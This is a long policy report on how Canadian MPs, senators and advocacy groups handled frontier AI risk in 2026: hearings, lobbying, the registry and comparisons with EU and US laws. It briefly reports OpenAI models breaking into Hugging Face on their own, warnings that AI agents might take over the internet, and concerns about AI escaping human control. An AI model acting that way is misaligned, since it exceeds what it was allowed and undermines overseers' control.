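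Members drew conclusions from the balance of witnesses. On 2 February, Thériault said that scientific consensus was becoming clearer with each meeting. But the parties suggest the witnesses, and a committee that hears nine people with the same view will hear agreement whether or not scientists in general agree. The witness list was unusually favourable to the safety organisations, which makes their failure to agree on a remedy more noticeable.

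### At the industry committee, 9 March 2026

Tessari L'Allié and two academics were the first witnesses in a new AI study by the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU). David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto had led a team at Anthropic that tested whether its AI could pursue hidden goals. Dugan O'Neil of Simon Fraser University wanted more investment in Canadian computing.

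In January, Tessari L'Allié told Saini that his group was not asking for much new regulation. Six weeks later, he called for an immediate moratorium on the latest AI agents, systems that can work on a task for hours and use a computer as a person would. He said hackers had used one to steal data on more than 100 million people from Mexican government systems. No member asked him which products the moratorium would cover or how Canada would enforce it.

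The Conservative MP Raquel Dancho asked Tessari L'Allié to explain the new development in basic terms. He replied, "We now have AI that can act," and said earlier systems could only talk. Dancho was most interested in his proposal for a permanent task force under the prime minister, and she asked Duvenaud for the best argument in its favour. Duvenaud said he hadn't thought much about it. Dancho thanked Tessari L'Allié for the idea.

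Michael Ma, a Liberal, asked whether current laws and programmes were enough to protect critical infrastructure, including hospitals and government agencies. "No, but they're not sufficient anywhere," said Tessari L'Allié. He supported Bill C-8, the government's cybersecurity bill, and thought Ottawa should speed up its work with the provinces and rethink it with AI agents in mind. C-8 deals with federally regulated systems such as banking, telecommunications and pipelines, so it would not have covered the hospitals Ma had asked about. When Ma asked about protecting data, Tessari L'Allié said his knowledge of the subject was limited.

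Gabriel Ste-Marie of the Bloc asked what had happened to the four recommendations AIGS had made to the committee two years earlier. Tessari L'Allié said there had been "baby steps", including the creation of CAISI. Ste-Marie then suggested a special House committee to follow AI continuously, which Tessari L'Allié welcomed. Duvenaud called it the least Parliament should do and doubted that it would change much.

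Ste-Marie also asked how to improve the national conversation on AI, one of the group's oldest demands. Tessari L'Allié still wanted broad consultation on jobs, but he said that on safety the government would have to act first and explain later, because there was no time. The white paper proposes that the public help decide whether anyone should build human-level AI, so this was a large concession, and nobody followed up on it.

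The Liberal MP Parm Bains put all his questions to O'Neil, mostly about supercomputers and Canadian AI companies. He also asked O'Neil, rather than the two witnesses who worked on safety, which safeguards responsible AI needs. The chair had already cancelled the last turns for questions because the meeting had started late.

### In the Senate

Leahy, by then ControlAI's US director, testified to the Senate transport and communications committee on 15 April 2026. The other witness was Emily Laidlaw, a law professor who was advising the government on online harms.

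Senator Donna Dasko asked what a superintelligent system would want, since it would not share human desires for wealth or happiness. Leahy replied, "The true answer is we don't know." He expected millions of AI systems to compete for power and resources, with unpredictable results. Dasko asked how these systems could take political control of a democracy. Leahy told her to imagine that every citizen had a personal KGB agent who could persuade, bribe or blackmail them. His answer described how AI could manipulate voters, but not how it would govern them. Dasko said, "I don't know where to begin," then asked Laidlaw which laws Canada already had.

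Duncan Wilson compared stopping superintelligence to squeezing Jell-O, because companies would move to more reckless countries. He asked what Canada could physically do to defend itself. Leahy answered with his proposals for an international regime and a right to self-defence. He did not describe any defence that Canada could build, and Wilson did not follow up.

Dawn Arnold found the testimony "somewhat panic-inducing" and asked whether any country was listening. Leahy said that more than 100 British parliamentarians now supported binding rules, and that the main obstacle elsewhere was that lawmakers had never heard of the problem. Paula Simons was not persuaded. She said she did not believe in the "Butlerian Jihad", the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, so she would put her questions to Laidlaw. She asked about children using ChatGPT and, later, about copyright. Julie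 Miville-Dechêne also chose to question Laidlaw, asking about chatbots that encourage suicide.

Laidlaw admitted that Leahy was frightening her too, and the chair joked about needing a blood pressure pill. The senators did not dwell on their fear for long. Laidlaw gave them proposals to discuss: a regulator and a list of bills to pass.

The Senate human rights committee considered AI as part of a study of human rights and economic security, with particular attention to vulnerable groups and the right to work. At its first meeting on the subject, in February, an industry department official spoke about bias, job training and the 46 companies that had signed the voluntary code. In April, David Lie of the University of Toronto warned the committee that AI was advancing beyond people's ability to control it. The terms of the study had largely set the topics already, and senators asked him about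 Australia's social media ban, AI tutors and Switzerland's publicly funded model.

### How the parties reacted

No MP told the safety witnesses at ETHI that the danger was imaginary. The parties differed over what to do about it first.

The Bloc was the most receptive party. Bloc MP Thériault spent nearly all his time on superintelligence, verification and a treaty, and he had usually read the witnesses' papers. But the restructuring of committees in April 2026 ended the Bloc's power to decide votes, so Thériault, the safety organisations' best ally, lost much of his influence.

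The Conservatives' positions were harder to classify. Barrett pressed for evidence and worried about hostile states, but he also described superintelligence as an existential crisis. Cooper wanted strict rules for children's chatbots but disliked the burden of European regulation. Mantle used the witnesses to criticise the government's priorities. Several of them would probably support a narrow law on child safety or cyber-attacks, but not necessarily a general one.

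Liberals tended to look for something the government was already doing. Lapointe and Church asked about CAISI. Sari argued repeatedly that Canada could educate people and control how they use AI, but could not stop AI development elsewhere. Church's interest in children and companies' legal responsibility was closest to Bill C-34, which the government introduced in June.

Chatbots' harm to children drew members away from long-term risk more than any other subject. These cases had victims, and MPs could legislate on them, with American bills to point to. The witnesses also encouraged the shift. Tessari L'Allié mentioned teenage suicides near the start of his statement, as an early sign of something worse, and Tegmark made child safety the first step of his plan.

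Jobs were the second big diversion. Hardy raised them repeatedly at ETHI and twice asked Krueger whether companies that replaced workers with AI were getting their money's worth. The first time, the chair ended Hardy's turn before Krueger could reply. Krueger eventually said that AI does not have to do a job better if it is much cheaper, and that investors were betting on future systems anyway. At INDU, Duvenaud made job losses his main subject and said Parliament's normal pace was better suited to them than to the dangers that worried Tessari L'Allié.

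### What the format does to an argument

A witness with an unfamiliar argument needs time to explain it, but committee members control nearly all of that time after the opening statements. On 2 February, Tegmark raised his hand to add to Aguirre's answer, and the chair stopped the clock to explain that members choose who replies.

Each questioner usually raised a new subject, so weak answers and plain errors went unchallenged. Tegmark told ETHI that thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, had caused more than 100,000 babies in North America to be born without arms or legs, and that the US Food and Drug Administration was created in response. The usual estimate is about 10,000 affected babies worldwide, few of them in North America, and the agency is decades older than the drug. The false figure is now in the parliamentary record, though his argument for testing products before sale did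 not depend on it.

Written material was the best way for witnesses to get around the limits on speaking time. Thériault quoted Miotti's brief to him so that Miotti could explain that he did not want to ban specialised AI. Church and Dancho both based questions on the AIGS white paper. At the end of Tessari L'Allié's hour at ETHI, the chair invited him to send the clerk anything he had left out.

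## How do organisations seek support from lawmakers outside hearings?

In a private meeting with lawmakers, an advocate can spend half an hour on a single argument and then make a request, whereas a witness at a hearing speaks to about a dozen lawmakers, who decide what to ask and for how long. ControlAI, the London-based non-profit that wants to prohibit superintelligence, has built its Canadian campaign around private meetings. Other groups rely more on letters, petitions and the press.

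### From cold contact to parliamentary action

ControlAI tries to inform everyone with a part in democratic decisions, from MPs to journalists, and asks each of them to take a public position. lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, divides its work with lawmakers into five steps:

1. Cold contact. Staff approach lawmakers they do not know. In Britain, where the campaign began in December 2024, they started with no contacts in Parliament.
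2. Private briefing. A staff member meets the lawmaker, online or in person, and explains the risk of extinction and how governments could prevent it.
3. Request to sign. The staff member asks the lawmaker to support a short written statement.
4. Public statement. ControlAI publishes the supporter's name, and some supporters go on to speak about the danger themselves.
5. Parliamentary action. Supporters use their powers as members, for example by seeking a debate or proposing an amendment.

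Miotti (2026) reports in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that lawmakers who had never heard of the risks often support the campaign by the end of the meeting. Some of them therefore sign after hearing only one side.

Samuel Buteau gives most of ControlAI's briefings to Canadian lawmakers. The group says it briefed more than 120 MPs and senators, over a quarter of Parliament, in just over nine months. It says Buteau alone briefed 34 in February 2026, about two and a half times the group's monthly average, and that no other non-profit's whole Canadian operation briefed as many that month. It does not say how long a meeting must last to count as a briefing.

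abramdemski, who talks with Buteau regularly, wrote on an online forum that he always concentrates on extinction and tries to stop politicians from conflating it with other issues. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute gave MPs nearly the opposite advice, which was to start with child safety because it was winnable. Buteau's approach makes it harder for a lawmaker to support the campaign while really thinking about deepfakes. But it also gives up the subject on which MPs were most willing to legislate.

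### The June 2026 statement

ControlAI launched its Canadian statement a few days before the government published its AI strategy on 4 June 2026. The statement describes superintelligent AI as systems that could, without anyone directing them, endanger a country's security, escape human control and destabilise international relations. It says that protecting Canadians from the development of such systems must be a national security priority, and calls for Canada to negotiate an international ban on them.

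The usual definition of superintelligence is based on ability, but ControlAI's is based on the danger of AI escaping human oversight. This makes ControlAI's statement easy to sign, since few politicians favour such AI. The definition would work less well in a treaty, because a developer could claim that its system was under control and therefore not superintelligent.

The supporters at the launch were:

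| Chamber and group | Names | Number of members |
|---|---|---|
| House, Liberal | Judy Sgro, Jonathan Wilkinson, Steven Guilbeault | 3 |
| House, Conservative | William Stevenson, Joël Godin, Cathay Wagantall, Arnold Viersen | 4 |
| House, Bloc Québécois | Martin Champoux, on behalf of the party's MPs | 21 |
| House, Independent | Simon-Pierre Savard-Tremblay | 1 |
| Senate, Independent Senators Group | Tony Loffreda, Kim Pate | 2 |
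| Senate, Canadian Senators Group | Colin Deacon | 1 |
| Senate, Conservative | Mary Jane McCallum | 1 |
| Total | | 33 |

abramdemski gave the total as 33 politicians. The list has only 13 names, so the total almost certainly counts every Bloc MP. The party won 22 seats in 2025, but Savard-Tremblay left its caucus in late May to run in Quebec's provincial election, as Saint-Arnaud (2026), in *Bloc Québécois MP Simon-Pierre Savard-Tremblay confirms switch to Parti Québécois*, reported. That left the 21 Bloc members in the House of Commons of Canada's *Party Standings in the House of Commons*. With the eight other MPs and four senators, they make exactly 33.

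Three more senators, Paulette Senior, Judy White and Jim Quinn, appear in AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. Senior chairs the Senate human rights committee, which has heard from ControlAI. Champoux is a vice-chair of the House heritage committee, which is reviewing Bill C-34, the social media and chatbot bill.

The 33 supporters hold 7.4% of the 448 seats in Parliament (8.5% of House seats and 3.8% of Senate seats). Their number equals about 27% of the 120 lawmakers ControlAI says it has briefed, or about 11% if only the 13 named people count. Neither percentage is a success rate for the meetings, because some Bloc MPs may never have met Buteau and other lawmakers may have signed without a briefing. The percentages also don't measure how firmly anyone holds the view. Champoux's signature shows that the Bloc has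 taken a position, but not that all 21 MPs would have signed on their own.

Three of the 174 Liberal MPs at the time signed the campaign's launch list, fewer than 2% of the caucus that controls the House. All three were former ministers no longer in cabinet. By the end of August, Wilkinson, Guilbeault, Wagantall and Savard-Tremblay had left the House, so Sgro was the only Liberal MP remaining from the list. The campaign therefore has cross-party support in name but depends heavily on the Bloc, which no longer has a deciding vote on committees.

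### What the British campaign achieved

ControlAI has used its method longest in Britain. By 5 May 2026, after 16 months and more than 160 meetings, 125 lawmakers had signed a statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. About three employees worked directly on the lobbying. About 48.5% of the lawmakers who did not already support the campaign before a meeting went on to sign. The Canadian figure of 27% is not comparable, because the British figure excludes people who signed without a meeting. The Canadian statement also goes further, calling for a prohibition.

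lgonza and a co-author compared the campaign with eight others in Britain and found that it was among the fastest and most efficient. They calculated that it recruited 94 lawmakers a year. But that total includes 32 members of the devolved legislatures, such as the Scottish Parliament, while the closest comparators counted only members of the House of Commons or House of Lords. The table adds a separate rate for the UK Parliament.

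| Campaign | Supporters | Period | Supporters per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, all legislatures | 125 | 16 months | 94 |
| ControlAI, UK Parliament only | 93 | 16 months | 70 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 | About 5.5 years | 45 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |

By the narrower count, ControlAI was slower than the People's Pledge and recruited about as many supporters per employee. It still did well for a small group with no famous backers and an unfamiliar subject. The Big Ask had many more staff and asked less of MPs, who only had to add their names to a parliamentary motion. But that campaign helped produce the Climate Change Act 2008, and ControlAI has no comparable result.

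Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and includes some ControlAI staff. They disclosed this conflict of interest and let ControlAI, which supplied much of their data, comment on a draft. lgonza also acknowledges that some lawmakers might have reached the same view without a briefing, and that another organisation might get different results from the same method. The Conservative Environment Network, one of the comparators, shows the risk of depending on a single party, as it fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election.

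The British campaign has reached the fifth step. The House of Lords held two debates in January 2026. In March, the MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors proposed an amendment that ControlAI had helped to draft. It would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or AI system in an emergency. Sobel then sought a ban on superintelligence, and American lawmakers have proposed one as well, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026). In September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support Sobel's bill. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, as *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported.

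### Letters, petitions and the press

ControlAI also offers Canadians an online tool for asking their MP to support a law against developing superintelligence, and invites them to join local chapters. In the United States and Britain, more than 30,000 people have used such tools to send over 160,000 messages. lgonza estimates that more than 10,000 British emails led directly to only five to ten signatures. Private meetings produced far more supporters per contact, though the emails may have persuaded some lawmakers to accept a meeting.

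OpenMedia, a digital rights group, has a similar tool for emailing MPs to ask for AI rules that respect rights. Users can edit the suggested letter and must give a full Canadian address, so the MP can see who is a constituent. An MP has little reason to answer identical emails from people who cannot vote in the riding.

The Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA) is collecting signatures on its own website for AI legislation that puts human rights first. The government does not have to respond to a private petition like this one. An official online petition to the House needs an MP to authorise it and at least 500 valid signatures, but once an MP presents it, the government must respond within 45 days. A private petition still lets an organisation build a list of supporters to contact again.

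Organisations and experts have often used open letters to press Parliament for different outcomes. In 2023, technology executives and researchers urged MPs to "strongly and urgently support" the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), while the government was looking for industry backing, The Logic reported. Later, 30 organisations and experts asked the House industry committee to separate AIDA from the privacy bill and start again with a full public consultation, according to ICLMG's *Advocates urge full public consultation on controversial AI legislation*.

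Those who signed the October 2025 letter against the government's 30-day consultation refused to endorse the process, which they called a "facade for manufacturing consent". They included the director of Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto (Citizen Lab, 2025). The government did not have to use the results of the signatories' alternative "people's consultation".

The same month, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed an international letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute organised the letter, which soon had more than 1,500 signatures, according to BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*. The support of two famous scientists with careers in Toronto and Montreal probably helps Canadian campaigners more than the total number of signatures. Hinton has also endorsed ControlAI's Canadian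 statement.

AI Governance and Safety Canada (AIGS) has fewer resources for this kind of work, and its 2025 election campaign drew little attention. According to a House of Commons transcript, it wants the government to do much of the work of informing the public by holding nationwide hearings.

Press coverage can bring an argument to people outside a hearing, though its reach is sometimes limited. A Senate witness's call for a ban made the headline of The Wire Report's *Feds must ban development of superintelligence to prevent democratic erosion* (2026), but only subscribers to the telecommunications and media publication could read the article. ControlAI also works with online video creators and, by its count, had helped them make 14 videos by January 2026, on channels with more than 20 million subscribers in total.

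### What the Lobbying Act requires

The federal Lobbying Act applies to people who are paid to communicate with public office holders about matters such as bills, regulations, government policy and grants. Consultants must register for each client. A company or organisation must register its employees' lobbying once it takes up a significant part of their time. Since January 2026, the Commissioner of Lobbying has set that threshold at eight hours over four weeks, down from 32.

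The Act has no general exemption for non-profits. It treats some common activities differently:

| Activity | Does it count as lobbying under the Act? |
|---|---|
| A non-profit's employee asks a senator to support a treaty | Very probably |
| A company's employee asks a minister to fund a data centre | Yes |
| An unpaid volunteer asks an MP to support a ban | No |
| A witness testifies or submits a brief to a parliamentary committee in public proceedings | No |

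Evidence given to committees is exempt from registration because it is already on the public record. Registered groups must disclose whether they ask the public to pressure officials, but the people who respond do not have to register.

Registrants must also file a monthly report on each oral, arranged communication with a designated public office holder, a category that includes ministers, MPs, senators and senior officials. Emails do not require a monthly report. Each report gives the date, the office holder and the subject. For an organisation's own staff, it names the most senior paid officer, even if that person did not take part, according to the Office of the Commissioner of Lobbying of Canada's *Recent Monthly Communication Reports*. Readers therefore cannot tell which employee took part or what the organisation asked for, because a subject such as "digital policy and legislation"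 could cover either supporting a bill or trying to stop it.

### Companies and safety groups in the registry

Lobbied Canada, an independent website, compiles the federal data. Its yearly totals include two AI companies and LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build safer AI:

| Organisation | Communications in a year | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 144 | AI and privacy legislation, online harms, government purchasing, funding for computing, advice to the Canadian AI Safety Institute |
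| LawZero | 12 | Funding for AI projects and computing, trade policy, the alliance with Germany |
| Anthropic | 11 | AI policy, intellectual property, online safety |

Lobbied Canada's *Cohere* page gives a total of 144, which may overstate the number of meetings the company had. The 20 most recent entries go back more than six months, so the total probably counts each official separately when several attended the same meeting. Even 20 contacts in that time would be more than LawZero or Anthropic had in a year.

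LawZero also does not fully represent the groups that want stricter laws. According to Lobbied Canada's *LawZero*, much of its contact with the government was about funding and computing power. Lobbied Canada's *Anthropic* lists online safety policy among the company's lobbying subjects but does not show which rules the company favoured.

ControlAI's 120 briefings and Cohere's 144 communications aren't directly comparable, because the first figure counts lawmakers and the second counts registered contacts. ControlAI mainly briefs individual MPs and senators, whereas the Investigative Journalism Foundation reported that Cohere registered to lobby nine government bodies, including the Prime Minister's Office. Because the Liberals have a majority in the House, a conversation with a minister's office is likely to affect policy more than one with an opposition MP.

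The AI minister, Evan Solomon, had 127 registered communications in a year, according to Lobbied Canada's *Evan Solomon*. Photonic, a quantum computing company, accounted for seven and the Canadian Medical Association for six. There is no sign in these figures that one AI company took up most of his time. In Britain, lgonza counted meetings at the technology department and found that industry voices outnumbered others by 8.7 to 1.

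### Foreign groups and industry influence

AIGS avoided American funders to protect its credibility in Ottawa. ControlAI is easier to criticise as foreign, and its US director represented it by video at the Senate in April 2026. Its best answer is that superintelligence built in any country would endanger Canadians, and that most of the companies trying to build it are foreign too. It can also point to Buteau's background in Canadian AI research.

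Whether lawmakers can find out who pays for a campaign matters more than whether the organisation running it has a foreign head office. The Lobbying Act makes registrants disclose government funding but not private donors, whether the organisation is Canadian or foreign. The foreign influence law that Parliament passed in 2024 is aimed at people acting for foreign states and state-controlled bodies, not at independent non-profits.

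Critics of industry influence have more evidence that companies get access to government than that this access affects decisions. The Investigative Journalism Foundation reported that Cohere had spent about $1 million on lobbying in Canada, the United States, Europe and Britain since 2023. Over roughly the same period, Cohere won agreements to help the Canadian and British governments adopt AI, as well as $240 million in Canadian funding. By comparison, AIGS had total revenue of $80,000 in 2025. Cohere may have won this support because the federal government wanted a domestic AI company to succeed, and its lobbying records cannot show how much difference the meetings made.

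*OpenAI Has Shown It Cannot Be Trusted. Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026) accuses OpenAI of pursuing Canadian government business while hiding what it knew about the Tumbler Ridge attacker, and calls for publicly owned AI instead. OpenAI says the attacker's messages did not meet its threshold for contacting the police, but that does not settle whether Ottawa should buy AI from a company that can withhold such information.

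Industry's defenders can reasonably argue that ministers need to hear from people who build and use AI. lgonza criticises the imbalance in Britain but accepts that meeting companies is part of a minister's job and does not prove undue influence. Cohere has also offered the Canadian AI Safety Institute technical advice that few organisations in the country could provide. But the company has a financial interest in any rules that follow from that advice, so the government would need independent experts to check it.

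## Should Canada regulate the most capable AI models itself?

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models, so a Canadian law regulating these models would mainly bind foreign firms. Its supporters have to show both that the danger justifies a law and that a Canadian law could change what those firms do abroad.

### The case for a law

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, acting on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. Canada was no better placed, since no Canadian law required OpenAI to tell Ottawa anything.

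Worse failures are possible, though nobody knows how likely they are. On 23 March 2026, Yoshua Bengio told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology about a poll in which 40% of AI researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. He wants companies to disclose how they manage risk and to show that their systems will not cause harms that scientists can anticipate (*Evidence, Number 029*, 2026).

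The law professor Emily Laidlaw told the Senate transport and communications committee in April that Canada could not keep relying on outdated, piecemeal laws. She said new laws should make companies manage the risks of their products, and should be similar enough to foreign laws that a company can comply with both. She also wanted "no-go zones", because managing a risk means accepting that some things will go wrong, and some AI failures would be too serious to accept. She did not think a single AI act would be enough, and suggested codes of practice while Parliament worked on new laws.

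Canada's leverage over foreign AI companies is access to its market of about 41 million fairly wealthy people, which is worth something to them but far less than the EU's market of 450 million. A law would also help Canada in treaty talks, because other governments can reasonably ask why they should restrict their developers at the request of a country that does not regulate any. A regulator that could demand information from companies would also have something to share with its foreign counterparts, while CAISI often has nothing to share.

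### Would companies withhold their models?

Barry Sookman, a lawyer who has negotiated hundreds of technology agreements, told the industry committee on 1 June that new AI laws would slow the technology's arrival in Canada (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence, Number 041*, 2026). He said international companies launch first where the market is large and the rules are easy to meet. He also said he had seen contract talks stall over who would bear the risk under laws like AIDA, even when these were only proposals.

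Recent history partly supports him. Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada in 2023 rather than pay publishers under a new law, though Google kept news on its services and agreed to pay $100 million a year. Google's chatbot reached Canada about seven months after it reached the EU, when AIDA was only a bill. The US government may also retaliate. In June 2025 Canada dropped its tax on large digital companies after Donald Trump broke off trade talks over it.

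Canada could best answer this objection by copying duties that companies already have elsewhere. Sookman objected mainly to "unique Canadian requirements". He said that many American state laws would be useful in Canada and would not unduly burden AI companies, which already have to obey them in their main market. He also accepted the need for caution with increasingly autonomous frontier systems and AI that controls critical infrastructure, so he is closer to Bengio on this subject than his opening argument suggests.

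Canadians can also lose access to a model even if Canada does not regulate it. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington.

Sookman also disputed the popular argument that regulation builds trust and so encourages people to use AI. He said that adoption had grown in Canada, Britain and the United States without AI-specific laws, and that the EU's law had not produced a "trust premium". He gave examples rather than data, but his point is plausible. Even if he is right, this barely weakens the argument for regulating frontier models, which is based on preventing disasters.

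### Who would benefit from the rules?

Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, fears that the largest American companies will shape safety rules to suit themselves. In Montreal on 16 September, he objected to a request from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for looser antitrust rules so that companies could cooperate on safety. Gomez said a few Silicon Valley firms should not set the bar and then "pull up the ladder behind them", The Canadian Press reported. Economists call this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

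Cohere competes with these companies and has an interest in lighter rules, but the worry is reasonable. A law can reduce the problem by exempting smaller developers. California and New York apply most duties only to groups with annual revenue above US$500 million, which would probably exempt Cohere for now. Such an exemption does not remove the danger of regulatory capture altogether. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while modest ones that matched existing company practice became law. Large companies may be trying more to keep safety requirements light than to exclude rivals.

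Gomez also called it "extremely misleading" to put a percentage on the chance of extinction, because such figures are guesses. He is right that a poll of researchers measures their opinions, not the risk. But Parliament does not need a precise probability to require tests or incident reports. It regulates nuclear plants and aircraft partly because accidents would be so serious. A developer's test results would also give the public better evidence than such polls.

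### Would it be the wrong law at the wrong time?

The law professor Michael Geist told the industry committee in March that the worst outcome would be to waste the present interest in AI on "the wrong legislation". He thought AIDA had been a rushed copy of the European approach and that reviving it under another name would repeat the mistake. He wanted Parliament to modernise privacy law first. He then proposed an AI transparency act that would make companies:

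- publish their policies, such as when they ban users or contact the police;
- disclose which works they used to train their models;
- report government and police requests that target users or seek to remove content.

Colin Bennett, a political scientist at the University of Victoria, disagreed at the same hearing. He found it hard to imagine a future for Canada without an overarching AI law, and thought the EU had got its categories about right.

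Geist's warning is a stronger argument against another AIDA than against a short law on frontier models. Such a law would not need a list of high-impact uses or years spent writing regulations to define them. If it mainly required companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, it could form part of his transparency act, though he did not propose that.

Sookman, like the federal official Mark Schaan, preferred to leave particular uses of AI to sector regulators. But no sector regulator is responsible for a model that a company is still testing in its own data centre.

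Parliament's time is a more serious constraint. MPs already have Bill C-34 and Bill C-36 to finish. Both deal with harms with identifiable victims, and a frontier bill that delayed either one would delay protection for those people. A short bill based on existing foreign law would need fewer hearings than AIDA did, and the government could give it to a different committee from the one studying chatbots. It should also be separate from other legislation, given what happened when the government bundled AIDA with privacy reform.

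### The calls to slow down in September 2026

Several people at the leading companies argued for a slower pace that month. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as hoping for voluntary slowdowns until the industry had shared safety standards. A few days later Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

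Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling for an immediate slowdown. He thought the Hugging Face break-in could have been far worse, and warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed with him. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, then asked for an American law that would require tests of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones.

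Trump called the danger a "Hoax", and other critics saw self-interest. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei was making the case for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. The French finance minister, Roland Lescure, said a slowdown would serve the American companies that were already ahead.

The companies' public statements matter more to Canada than their motives. None of the chief executives asked for a Canadian law, but a company that asks Washington for compulsory tests will find it harder to tell Ottawa that they are unworkable. It could still object to taking a separate test in every country, which is another reason for Canada to accept results from elsewhere. If the critics are right about the companies' motives, Canada has more reason to want a public regulator, because without one the companies would decide among themselves what pace is safe.

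### What the EU, California and New York require

The EU and the two states now have laws on frontier models, which they define by the total number of calculations used in training. The EU's threshold is lower, so its law covers more models.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
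| Models with the strictest duties | At least 10²⁵ calculations, or chosen by the regulator | More than 10²⁶, from a developer with revenue above US$500 million | As in California, if someone develops, deploys or operates the model at least partly in New York |
| Managing risk | Evaluate the model; assess and reduce risks; protect it from theft | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks | Same |
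| Before release | Prepare technical documents for the regulator | Publish a report that summarises the risk assessments | Same |
| Outside evaluation | Expected under a voluntary code, with exceptions | Optional, but the company must disclose any it used | Same |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
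| Registration | Foreign companies must appoint a representative in the EU | None | Every two years |
| Maximum penalty | The greater of €15 million and 3% of global revenue | US$1 million per violation | US$1 million, then US$3 million for later violations |
| Can the regulator keep a dangerous model off the market? | Yes | No | No, though the state can ask a court to stop violations |

Under the state laws, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or US$1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime with little human involvement, or escaping its developer's or user's control. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) notes that neither state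 specifies which tests a company must run. A company could therefore comply with the law by publishing a clear but weak plan.

The state laws cover models that a company uses only internally. In California, large developers must send the state a summary of the risks from this internal use every three months. Bill C-34 would not cover such models, so this reporting duty is probably the most useful one for Canada to copy.

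Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring large developers to have annual independent audits, according to KPMG. But Congress may override all the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal to do so for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a later Senate draft would also override the state rules, but would replace them with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. A Canadian law that simply referred to California's could therefore suddenly lose its basis. Parliament would do better to write the duties into its own statute and let the regulator accept equivalent foreign reports.

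The EU has the strongest powers, since it can evaluate models and restrict their access to the market (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bengio told MPs that all but one of the American companies had accepted the EU's code, which he said mostly made them publish what they were already doing. He is not neutral, because he chaired one of the groups that drafted the code, but the companies' acceptance suggests that similar duties in Canada would not drive them away.

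Canada may find it easier to obtain the powers to regulate the most capable AI models than to hire the people to use them. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Canada would struggle to hire even that many specialists, so it would need to share evaluations with the EU and the UK.

### Enforcing a law against a company with no Canadian office

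Parliament can regulate a frontier model that a Texas company sells to Canadians online, even if the company has no staff or property in Canada. The Privacy Commissioner already takes the same view of privacy law. Collecting a fine is harder, because American courts generally do not enforce another country's penalties. The most useful duties are therefore those that Canada can make a condition of selling in the country or check from Ottawa.

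| Duty to copy | How Canada could enforce it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Register and appoint a representative in Canada | Make both a condition of sale | The company may prefer to leave |
| Publish a safety plan and a report on each new model | Check the company's website | Officials cannot easily tell whether the company follows its plan |
| Report serious incidents | Require a copy of any report to New York, California or the EU | The company may hide an incident from everyone |
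| Summarise the risks of internal use | Require a copy of the summary for California | Canadian inspectors cannot enter a building in Texas |
| Have an independent audit | Accept the audit that Illinois requires | The auditor depends on the company for access and payment |
| Stop supplying a dangerous model | Order Canadian businesses to stop selling or hosting it | Some people would still reach it through foreign services |

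Registration should come first because the other measures are easier to enforce once officials know whom to contact. Under New York's version, large developers must name their owners and three contacts, pay a share of the programme's costs, and face a penalty of US$1,000 for each day they operate without a valid filing. The state opened registration in November, and its attorney general created a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

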